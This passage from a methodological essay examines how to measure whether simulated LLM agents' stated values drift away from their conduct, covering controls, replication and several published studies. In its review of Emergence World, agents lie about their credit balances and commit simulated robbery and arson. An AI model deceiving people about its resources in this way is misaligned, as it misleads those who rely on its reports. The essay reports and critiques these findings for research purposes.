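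The gap also shrinks under other weights, though by different amounts. It falls from 0.30 to 0.20 with the first wave's mix of requests in both waves, and from 0.57 to 0.50 with the second wave's mix. These results do not show that Mara has become more consistent, because the interval for the change with equal weights includes zero (about −0.38 to 0.22) and two of the four rates are based on only five requests.

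The adjustment so far applies only to Mara's conduct. When she predicts what she will do with the next ten neighbours, she may be picturing friends. It is better to ask her about friends and strangers separately and weight the two answers the same way as the two rates. She might predict nine gifts in ten to friends and three in ten to strangers. Most of her gap would then disappear.

Sometimes the agent's own conduct changes the mix of requests. If Mara's friends had stopped asking after a few refusals, those refusals would have caused the shift towards strangers, and the adjustment would hide part of that effect. The researcher should check the log for who stopped asking and when, to see which explanation fits, and report the gap with and without the adjustment. The weights and categories, like the coding prompt, need to be fixed before anyone sees the results, because almost any change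 will disappear under some way of splitting the requests.

### Other changes that can look like drift

An agent's memory grows during a run, and its length alone can affect conduct. In the repeated games of *The Memory Curse* (2026), agents with no record of earlier rounds hardly reciprocated. Cooperation rose sharply on most models when they could see the last two rounds, then fell as the visible history got longer. An occasional accidental defection set off retaliation, and the record of it stayed in the prompt. Mara might become less generous in the same way, because her prompt accumulates old quarrels. That would be a real change in her conduct, but weak evidence about the effect of the shortage or whatever else the researcher is studying. As a precaution, the researcher can delay the first wave until her memory fills the space in the prompt, so that every later prompt contains about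 the same amount of history. The researcher can also show some copies from the second wave only as much history as Mara had in the first.

Interviews that the agent remembers also accumulate. By the fifth wave, Mara could remember four earlier predictions, and if she tried to live up to them, her gap would shrink a little with every wave. Interviewing forked copies of her prevents this. To check that the interviews don't affect the original Mara, the researcher can leave some runs without interviews until the last wave and compare her enacted values in that wave with those from the other runs.

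A score near the top of its scale can't rise much. If Mara says 0.90 and starts to give more, her stated value can barely rise with her giving, so the gap has to shrink. Conduct can also hit a ceiling. Chen's agents first divided points between a member of their own group and an outsider, with no option to keep any. On GPT-5.6 Terra, the group labels alone produced so much favouritism that ten rounds of shared history added only 0.43 points. When agents could keep points for themselves, the labels mattered much less and history added 7.75 points. A researcher who ran only the first version would have concluded that experience barely changes these agents. The pilot should therefore check both the interview questions and the choices for ceilings.

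Regression to the mean is a problem whenever the researcher selects agents for their extreme scores. Suppose a village has twenty agents whose true gap is 0.30, each measured as precisely as Mara in the first wave. Chance alone would give one of them a measured gap of about 0.51. If the researcher follows up that agent, its next score will be about 0.30 on average, and its gap will seem to have shrunk. The researcher can avoid this by following all the agents, or by using half of the first-wave requests to select agents and the other half to calculate their starting scores.

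The model that plays the agents may change during a long run, especially if the provider updates it, and this can look like a change in the gap. When Kang and colleagues tested office assistants, compliance with the rules differed by less than 1 percentage point between runs on the same model. It was 3.3 points higher on Gemma 4 31B than on GLM-5.3-Flash, although stated commitment was near the maximum on both. If a simulation switched from GLM-5.3-Flash to Gemma 4 31B halfway through, the gap would therefore appear to close. A switch doesn't always matter, since DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash differed by only 0.7 points, no more than two runs of one model might.

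Researchers can miss a change in model version. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) disclose in a footnote to *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* that their early DeepSeek runs with conversation used one model name and the runs without conversation used another, and that they have no record of the exact versions. Part of the difference between the DeepSeek conditions could therefore come from a difference in model version. Saving the version with every call, or running an open-weight model locally, avoids this problem.

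Coders can change as well. A person may get stricter after coding many refusals, and a provider can update a coding model as easily as an acting one. It is safest to wait until the run ends, shuffle the cases from all the waves and code them in one batch. Even then, later cases may be harder to judge. In *Stable Personas*, agreement between the three rating models fell from .83 at turn 6 to .69 at turn 18, although the raters and their instructions stayed the same.

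Finally, the average gap can change because agents die or leave. Suppose five villagers have a gap of 0.10 and five have a gap of 0.50, for an average of 0.30. Four of the first five starve because they gave their food away. The average among the living rises to 0.43, although no villager's gap has changed. Comparing only agents who were alive in both waves removes this error, but the result then applies only to survivors, so the researcher should also report how many died and what their gaps had been.

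### Control runs

A researcher who deals with these causes one at a time may miss one that nobody has thought of. Control runs help because they start from the same saved state as the main runs but leave out whatever the researcher is testing.

In a run with frozen memory, Mara faces the same requests on the same days, but the software stores nothing new. Her gap can then change only because of the requests, the current scene, sampling or a change of model or coder. In a run with neutral events, her memory grows as usual, but nothing that happens is relevant to sharing food. This control includes the effects of a longer history and of having talked and written a lot. Suppose the gap grows by 0.20 in runs with a food shortage, 0.08 in runs with neutral events and 0.01 in runs with frozen memory. The shortage then accounts for about 0.12 of the growth, and most of the remaining 0.08 comes from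 the growing memory.

Zheng and colleagues used a similar set of controls to study how conversation changes agents' answers. They gave eight identical copies of a model one of two private briefs on how to divide a budget, then asked the copies to fill in a ten-item personality questionnaire unrelated to budgets before and after one of three treatments. The score is the total change across five traits, each measured on a five-point scale:

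| Between the two questionnaires | Community grants | Workforce budget |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Thirty rounds of writing alone | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| Thirty rounds of conversation | 1.68 | 1.63 |

The first row shows the noise floor. Nothing happened to these agents, and their answers changed only because of sampling. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the questionnaire with sampling switched off, the change was exactly zero.

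Conversation added about 0.9 to this floor in both scenarios, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0008 and 0.0039). But agents that wrote alone, with the same number of model calls, showed at least three quarters of that increase. The additional increase from conversation, 0.23 and 0.20, wasn't statistically significant. Without the second row, a researcher would probably have attributed the whole effect to social contact. The outcome also measures only what agents say about themselves, so it shows that stated scores can change during a run, but not whether the gap between what agents say and what they do would change.

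A control event should resemble the real one as closely as possible. Chen compared news of a group member's success with neutral news about the same member. In the GPT-4-series models that responded, identification with the group rose by 0.4 to 0.7 points after the success, but about half of that rise also appeared after the neutral news, so merely mentioning the member had an effect. For Mara, the control for a food shortage could be an equally long series of announcements about repairs to the village hall.

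### Runs as the unit of replication

Agents in the same village live through the same events and influence each other, so a village of twenty-five agents doesn't provide twenty-five independent measurements of how the gap changes. If one agent convinces everyone that the harvest will fail, the whole village may stop sharing. The twenty-five changes would then largely result from one chance event that might not happen in another run.

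The usual correction is the design effect, which shows by how much shared history inflates the apparent amount of evidence:

design effect = 1 + (agents per run − 1) × correlation between agents in the same run

The highest correlation that Zheng and colleagues estimated among their eight agents was 0.129, which gives a design effect of about 1.9. At that correlation, eight agents provide about as much information as four independent ones, and Mara's village of twenty-five would provide about as much as six. The estimate was near zero or negative in other conditions, so the dependence varies, and a researcher with only one run can't estimate it.

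Treating each run as the unit of analysis is therefore safest. Chen reduced each comparison to one number per society. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* describes thirty runs of the same simulated forum that differ only in their random seeds, so the confidence intervals reflect differences between runs.

Thirty long runs may be too expensive, but three of each kind are too few for a strict test. Six runs can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so an exact test cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.10, even if every shortage run shows more growth than every control run. The minimum falls to 0.03 with four runs of each kind and below 0.01 with five. If the budget is limited, adding runs is usually better than adding villagers.

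A multilevel model uses the data from every agent and wave while respecting this structure. For a comparison of shortage and control runs over two waves, a simple one is:

gapᵢⱼₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Sⱼ + β₃(t × Sⱼ) + uⱼ + wⱼt + vᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼₜ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| i, j, t | The agent, the run and the wave (0 for the first wave, 1 for the second) |
| Sⱼ | 1 if run j has a shortage, 0 if it is a control run |
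| β₀ | The average gap in control runs in the first wave |
| β₁ | How much the gap changes in control runs |
| β₂ | How much shortage and control runs differ before the shortage starts |
| β₃ | How much more the gap changes in shortage runs |
| uⱼ, wⱼ | How far run j departs from the average in its starting gap and in its change |
| vᵢⱼ | How far agent i departs from its run's average in both waves |
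| eᵢⱼₜ | What is left over, including measurement error |

With the invented figures from the previous section and a starting gap of 0.30 everywhere, β₀ is 0.30, β₁ is 0.08, β₂ is 0 and β₃ is 0.12. The researcher wants to know whether β₃ differs from zero. Leaving out wⱼ amounts to assuming that every control run would change by the same amount apart from measurement error. The villagers would then count as separate replications, and the interval around β₃ would be too narrow.

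Researchers should also fit the same model to the stated and enacted values separately, to see which of them changed. If the mix of requests changes, the formula should use the adjusted gap.

Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues treated turns as a source of random variation and found that they accounted for 1.3 per cent of the variance in ratings. But the personas ranged from almost no ADHD to a great deal and accounted for 80 per cent of the variance, so even a fall of 3.5 points looks small by comparison. A term for the direction of change, such as β₁, would measure drift more directly.

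### Time to the first contradiction

Rates and averages may not show when an agent first breaks its word. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the time until death or relapse, can be used to study this timing, but it requires a clearly defined event. If an agent promises never to turn away a sick neighbour, its first refusal is such an event, but a single refusal doesn't contradict Mara's prediction that she would give nine times in ten.

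The basic quantity is the hazard, the chance that the event happens at a given step if it hasn't happened before. The share of agents that get through the first t steps is the product of their chances of getting through each one:

survival to step t = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₜ)

Suppose Mara makes her promise in twenty runs. In four of them she refuses the first sick neighbour, a hazard of 0.20. In two of the other sixteen she refuses the second, a hazard of 0.125. She refuses nobody after that, so survival is 0.80 × 0.875 = 0.70. Runs that end before she refuses anyone are "censored", which means the analysis counts them for as long as they last without assuming she would have kept her promise forever. Each step should be a request, not a day, because she can't break the promise on a day when nobody is ill.

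*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) applied this method to 84,540 agents in a version of the marshmallow test. At each of twenty steps, the agent could wait or eat one marshmallow, which ended the episode. If it waited to the end, it got two. The agents ran on eight models, mostly small or old, such as GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model played in 64 conditions, which varied the character's age and craving for marshmallows, whether the agent saw what other agents did, and whether it had to question itself before acting.

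Most agents waited. Bogdanov and colleagues report that 17.6 per cent ate the marshmallow, though their count of 14,025 is 16.6 per cent of the total. A regression model estimated how each condition changed the odds of eating at a given step among agents that were still waiting:

| Comparison | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Child instead of adult | 8.65 |
| Elderly person instead of adult | 5.60 |
| Neutral about marshmallows instead of craving them | 0.26 |
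| Required instead of optional self-questioning | 1.10 |
| Alone instead of seeing other agents' choices | 0.99 |

The way the hazard changed over the run also differed between models. It stayed low throughout for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite it was concentrated in the first few steps, while for Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small it rose a second time near the end. An average over the whole run would hide these differences, which matter for deciding when to interview the agents.

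About 6 per cent of agents ate at the first opportunity, and they made up more than a third of all the agents that ever ate. These agents didn't drift, because they never waited. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025), which studied models under pressure to change correct answers, excluded such cases by keeping only conversations in which the first answer was right. Every later error was therefore a change from what the model had already done. A study of Mara could likewise start with runs in which she makes the promise and keeps it the first time, and report the immediate failures separately.

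Nobody interviewed the agents first, so eating the marshmallow also doesn't contradict anything they had said. An agent playing a child who craves marshmallows is arguably in character when it eats one, and the high odds for children may even show that the persona worked.

Bogdanov and colleagues measured contradiction within the reasoning that agents wrote just before they ate. A program searched this reasoning for statements in favour of both waiting and eating. It found them in 0.8 per cent of early failures and 2.8 per cent of late ones. They were also more common in reasoning with many words such as "because" and "however", though this association was very weak (a rank correlation of 0.04). Both patterns could come partly from differences between models. Devstral Small, which was prone to late failures and wrote densely argued reasons, contradicted itself in 4.6 per cent of cases, compared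 with 0.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which tended to fail early.

The same kind of sorting happens within a single model. In Mara's twenty runs, the hazard fell from 0.20 to 0.125 to zero. This could have happened without her becoming more reliable in any run, because the runs in which she was readiest to refuse dropped out first. In the marshmallow study, the average share of peers that waiting agents had seen eat could go down over time, even though it can only go up within an episode, because the agents that had seen the most eating were more likely to eat and leave.

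To adapt the method to Mara, the researcher would fork her before each sick neighbour's request and ask some of the copies whether she still holds to her promise. If they say yes and she then refuses to help, her conduct contradicts her stated value. If they say no before she first refuses, her stated value has changed before her conduct, and the refusal no longer contradicts it. Because the analysis stops at the first contradiction, a Mara who refuses once and then helps nineteen people gets the same result as one who never helps again. The researcher can distinguish them only by her rate of helping in later waves.

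## What repeated measurements have shown

It is hard to find a published study that has repeatedly interviewed the same agents over a long run and scored their actions on the same scale as their answers. Studies that follow agents over time mostly measure only what the agents say (the values they express in conversation or their answers to a repeated survey) or only their logged actions. One study measures both in the same unit, but only for six rounds of a game.

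### A mismatch from the first conversations

Atif and colleagues built 1,238 personas from respondents to the World Values Survey, a large international survey of beliefs and values. Each persona combined a respondent's background with a position on two dimensions. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and authority, to secular-rational ones, such as science and individual choice. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and creativity. A persona could favour either end of a dimension or fall in the middle.

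Pairs of personas then held 3,895 conversations on subjects such as water limits for farmers and the retirement age, with each persona taking part in about six. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, classified the values each persona expressed in its first two conversations and over its whole history. Under the strict criterion, a persona counted as faithful if Gemini placed it clearly on its assigned side. The lenient criterion also accepted a rating of "balanced".

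| Model | Faithful in first two conversations (strict) | Drifted (strict) | Faithful in first two conversations (lenient) | Drifted (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% | 52.5% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% | 47.5% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% | 37.1% | 2.4% |

The drift figures appear to be shares of all personas, so a persona that consistently expressed the wrong values from the start counts as stable. Based on these figures, the typical failure is an early mismatch that persists.

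The distribution of values across the population fits this reading. On Gemma, 10.3 per cent of personas were assigned both traditional and survival values, and 39.2 per cent were judged to hold both at the end. Atif and colleagues attribute such distortions to repeated interaction. But if only 6.4 per cent of the personas drifted, drift can explain at most about 6 points of that 29-point increase, and the rest must have been there by the second conversation. A researcher who first measured these agents halfway through the run could easily have attributed this earlier mismatch to the conversations.

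The personas' communication style may partly cause their unfaithfulness. Atif and colleagues assigned styles at random, and a persuasive style raised the odds of unfaithfulness about threefold on Gemini and Gemma and fivefold on GPT-4o. They suspect that prompting a persona to persuade activates general habits of argument that compete with its assigned values.

Background details may also make personas less faithful to their assigned values. When the personas contained only those values, strict faithfulness rose to 71 per cent on GPT-4o, 68.3 per cent on Gemini and 39 per cent on Gemma. But this test used only 82 personas, spread evenly over the possible combinations of values, whereas about a fifth of the personas in the full sample were in the middle on both dimensions. Personas in the middle were the least likely to be faithful, so a sample with fewer of them would probably have scored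 better even with the background details left in.

The topics could also explain some of the mismatch. In all three models, the most common shift was among personas with traditional values, who moved from the middle of the survival dimension to its survival end. Water limits, unemployment benefits and retirement all concern people's livelihoods, so a persona could talk mostly about economic security because of the subject. By Ajzen and Fishbein's rule, a few discussions of work and income are a poor match for a general position inferred from ten survey questions.

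The study measures something close to what agents do, since the log includes their conversations, but the agents didn't have to give anything up in them. It didn't interview the agents, and a persona with secular values that argues for tradition might also favour tradition in an interview, in which case it would have no value-action gap. Han and colleagues found that a persona changed a model's questionnaire answers far more than its behaviour, so I would guess that many of these agents would repeat their assigned values in an interview and show a gap from the start, but nobody measured this.

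The low drift is also weak evidence of stable values, because the simulation favoured stability. The prompt for every turn restated the persona's assigned values and stated that values are "deeply ingrained" and take time to change. After each conversation, a summary was added to the agent's memory with an estimate of how far the discussion had reinforced or shifted its values, so later conversations included an estimate of the drift that the researchers wanted to measure.

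The judging probably lowered the drift figures further. The judge rated the first two conversations and the whole history in a single answer, and the first two made up about a third of the average history. Its prompt also contained the participant's details, which a blind coder wouldn't see. On 40 conversations that two people also rated, its agreement with them was 0.41 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.67 with one person and 0.35 with the other. If values are this hard to read from a conversation, two independent ratings of an unchanged persona would probably differ more than 1.9 per cent of the time, so the judge may simply have given two matching answers.

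### Forecasts over six rounds

In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) compared what models predicted with what they did in the Trust Game. In each round, the first player gets $10 and decides how much to send to a partner. The partner receives triple that amount and decides how much to return. Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B played characters who moved first. The partner followed a fixed rule, returning at most $1, $3 or $5 however much it received.

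The model predicted how much its character would send in each of six rounds, and the researchers compared each prediction with the amount sent. For most pairings of model and partner, the average error grew almost steadily from the first round to the sixth. For Llama 3.1 8B with the $3 and $5 partners, however, the error stayed flat or fell slightly.

This could mean that distant actions are harder to predict, or that the gap between what the character says and what it does grows as it gains experience. Mannekote and colleagues attribute it to distance, but they also describe the model as making each forecast just before the round it concerns, which would keep the distance constant.

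The prompt for a forecast contains the character, the partner's rule and the round number. The prompt for an action contains the character and the results of all earlier rounds, but not the partner's rule. By the sixth round, the acting character has five rounds of history that the forecast prompt doesn't seem to include. Distance from the start, experience of the game and the difference between the two prompts therefore increase together, so the design can't separate their effects.

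A researcher could separate them by forking the character before each round and asking the copies about every round still to come. These are invented average errors:

| When the copies answer | Error for round 1 | Error for round 3 | Error for round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before round 1 | $1.00 | $2.00 | $3.50 |
| Before round 3 | | $1.00 | $2.50 |
| Before round 6 | | | $1.00 |

Here the error depends only on how far ahead the copies predict. A forecast for the next round is off by $1.00 whether the character is new to the game or has played five rounds. Next-round errors of $1.00, $2.00 and $3.50 would instead have meant that the gap widened with experience.

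The published results also use absolute errors, so they don't show whether the characters sent more or less than predicted. Some of the error was probably noise in the forecasts. In one sample, a character facing the $1 partner predicted that he would send nothing in the first round, $3 in the second and third, and nothing in the fourth, although every round began with a fresh $10 and the partner's rule never changed. The model's explanation for the first-round forecast referred to the partner's consistent record of returning $1, but no rounds had been played yet.

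A separate experiment in the same study bears on whether agents should remember their interviews. Mannekote and colleagues asked each model to rank groups of people by how trusting they are, such as people with high, moderate and low openness. The model then played 50 characters for one round each, and the researchers correlated its ranking with the average amount each group sent. They repeated this with the model's own rankings in the playing prompt, and with altered versions of them. The figures are correlations between the rankings and the money sent:

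| Rankings in the playing prompt | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| The model's own | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Slightly altered | 0.30 | −0.14 | 0.08 |
| Heavily altered | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.14 |

Both Llama models acted more consistently with their earlier statements after reading them, but in Gemma, reading them removed the agreement between statements and conduct. The Llama models didn't follow altered rankings, so they weren't just obeying the text. The measure is coarse, though, because a trait with two groups, such as citizenship, can only give a correlation of 1 or −1, and with three groups, swapping two neighbours lowers a perfect correlation to 0.5. The rankings were also generalisations about groups of people, so the result is only loosely relevant to an agent that remembers its own promise.

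### A repeated survey and a draft constitution

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) repeatedly interviewed agents about their values in *On the Dynamics of Multi-Agent LLM Communities Driven by Value Diversity*. They placed Llama 3.1 70B agents in groups of 4, 10 or 30. Most agents acquired their values from stories about ethical dilemmas. The model wrote a story that reflected one of Schwartz's values, and the agent then drew its own values from the story. Some groups had similar values, others had mixed values, and control groups had none assigned.

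The agents spent 25 rounds inviting each other to private conversations. Every five rounds they answered a short survey based on Schwartz's values, which might ask them to choose between two principles. This would give five measurements of each agent's stated values, enough to tell a passing change from a lasting one.

According to the abstract, diversity makes values more stable and extreme diversity makes them unstable, but the results include no survey scores and no measure of stability. Readers can't tell how much the answers changed, or whether they changed more than they would have if the researchers had asked the same question twice in a row. The paper also doesn't specify whether the agents remembered the survey.

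After the 25 rounds, each agent proposed two rules for the community. Huang, Zhao and colleagues sorted the proposals by the political philosopher whose ideas they resembled: Rousseau for consensus and cooperation, Locke for individual rights and fair procedure, and Hobbes for hierarchy and order. Nearly 90 per cent of the control group's rules resembled Rousseau's ideas. In the groups with assigned values, 80.3 per cent resembled Rousseau's and 15.7 per cent resembled Locke's. Agents with power or security as a value were more likely than others to propose rules that resembled Hobbes's ideas.

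So the assigned values still influenced what agents wrote at the end of the run. This isn't evidence that the values were stable, because each agent had a description of its values from the beginning, and the model could have produced the same rules in the first round. The proposals are also closer to stated values than to enacted ones, since an agent gives up nothing by proposing a rule against lying, and no agent had to live under the rules afterwards. A third stage in which agents had chances to break their own rules would have measured enacted values as well.

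The invitations might be better evidence of the values agents act on, because an agent can accept or decline each one and its choice is recorded. A researcher could compare an agent's survey answers about universalism with how often it accepts invitations from agents whose values differ from its own. The researcher would have to exclude invitations that arrive during another conversation, because the agent ignores those automatically.

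### Fifteen days of logged actions

Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) report the longest of these runs in *Emergence World*. Their company, Emergence AI, also built the simulation. They ran five worlds for fifteen days, each with ten agents and the same roles, rules and starting conditions. Four worlds used a single model for all ten agents, a different one in each, and the fifth mixed the four models. Agents had to buy energy with credits to survive, and they could vote on laws, publish articles, or punch, rob and burn things down.

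| World | Agents alive at the end | Crimes as a share of actions | New articles in the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0% | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 5.3% | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 4.6% | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4% | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | From 0.04% for Claude agents to 4.2% for Gemini agents | 15 |

The software kept a detailed record of conduct, logging every action, message, vote and memory entry (70,489 actions in all), but Akkil and colleagues describe no interview or value questionnaire. Their eleven indicators cover topics such as survival, crime, voting, exploration and inequality. The closest thing to a stated value is the "soul", a list where agents can record their core beliefs. It is a poor substitute for an interview because each agent decides when to write in it, and the software puts the entries into later prompts as truths that override everything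 else. A belief recorded there could therefore cause the conduct that a researcher wants to compare it with.

The study also lacks a clear baseline of assigned values. In the Grok world, violence began within hours, when an agent called Blackbox punched one called Anchor, who hit back. Anchor's assigned role was to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations, and Blackbox's was to take what it could, so both may have been acting in character. Every agent's prompt also listed punching as a way to gain influence, while describing violence as criminal.

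Several kinds of conduct did change during the runs, including lying in the Claude world, which had no crimes. A language model searched the log for deception, and Akkil and colleagues checked what it flagged against records of agents' credit balances. It flagged 29 actions in the Claude world, all on or after the tenth day of the log. In 18, an agent that still had credits to spend claimed to have none, usually while asking others for some. The other 11 were part of experiments in which agents spread false claims to see how others would react.

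This is weak evidence that the agents became less honest. One lie sent to five agents counts as five flags, and Akkil and colleagues estimate that the 29 flags represent about six episodes. The count also doesn't account for how often the agents had a chance to lie. If credits ran short in the second week, the agents had more reasons to beg and more opportunities to lie about their balance.

On the first day, the same group of agents had passed a law that public research claims must be testable. The later lies may not show a gap between professed and practised honesty, because the law covered research, not begging, and the agents who voted for it may not be the ones who lied. The log contains each agent's votes, so someone could check whether the agents who lied had voted for the law.

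Counts from the Gemini world are just as hard to interpret. The classifier flagged 249 actions there in the first seven days of the log and 514 in the last seven. The flags include failed attempts and memory entries about earlier crimes, and those entries could become more common as the agents' histories grow. The agents may also have been more active in the last seven days.

In the mixed world, the number of crimes rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behaviour had reached saturation or that the population had developed some restraint. Deaths are at least as plausible an explanation. Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 91 per cent of the crimes. Both Claude agents seem to have been among the three survivors, which would mean that at least one of Flora and Mira died. The classifier's flags also fell abruptly, from 34 on one day to 1 and 2 on the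 last two days, which fits a death better than gradual reform.

*Emergence World* uses the term "normative drift" for cases where a model behaves differently among agents that run on other models. Crimes made up 4.6 per cent of Grok agents' actions in a world with only Grok agents and 0.4 per cent in a world with mixed models. This compares agents in two populations, so it doesn't show whether the same agents changed over time. The agents also had different opportunities for crime, since many crimes in the Grok world were retaliation for earlier ones.

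One agent's behavior did change over time. Kade, a Claude agent, committed no violations in 1,826 actions in the Claude world. In the mixed world, Flora burned down Kade's home and burned the library twice. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice, its only violations in 4,122 actions. Three acts against one arsonist don't amount to a lasting change in values, and Kade had no arsonist to retaliate against in the Claude world.

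Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times, but all the figures come from one run per world. They report that the overall outcomes were similar across runs but the numbers varied, so small differences between the worlds mean little. Some counts are also inconsistent, such as Flora's arsons, which number 28 in one place and 56 in another.

Survival is an even less direct measure of values than crime, because a community can grow or shrink without any agent becoming more or less faithful to its values. *Human Values Matter* follows the population of a simulated community. Giving every agent benevolence made the community more stable, and giving every agent tradition made it less stable. Removing tradition produced a brief boom.

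### Combining results from different studies

These studies can't be combined to show a growing gap, because self-reports and behaviour have to come from the same agents to measure a change in it. The self-reports that barely moved came from the personas with ADHD in the study by Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, while the conduct that changed a good deal was in *Emergence World*. Suppose a Claude agent's rate of honesty about its credits fell from 0.9 to 0.7. If it still claimed to be as honest as before, its gap grew by 0.2. If it had come to say that some lies are necessary, and predicted telling the truth 0.2 less often, its gap didn't change. The log of its behaviour alone wouldn't show which of these happened.

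The early mismatch that Atif and colleagues found also doesn't rule out a larger one later. Their agents only talked, for about six conversations, and every prompt included their assigned values. Agents that have to compete for food or credits might act much less consistently with what they say. Even in short experiments, the mismatch didn't change over time in the same way. Agents' public and confidential answers diverged over five turns only when they had a reason to please someone, and the timing of failures in the marshmallow test depended on the model.

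Researchers could still conduct some of the missing interviews. Akkil and colleagues released their prompts and logs, and they report that anyone can reconstruct an agent's full prompt at any turn from its role and the state of the world. For an agent that lied about its credits, a researcher could rebuild the prompt from the first day, from just before the lie and from the last day. The researcher could then give each prompt to a copy of the agent, ask how often it would tell the truth about its balance in the next ten requests for help, and check the predictions against the original agent's credit records.

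This would work only if the released logs include the agents' memories and the provider still offers the same model version. The new answers would also cover only one run of each world. They could show whether one liar's answers changed before its conduct did, but a general claim about Claude agents would need several more runs, with the interviews planned from the start.
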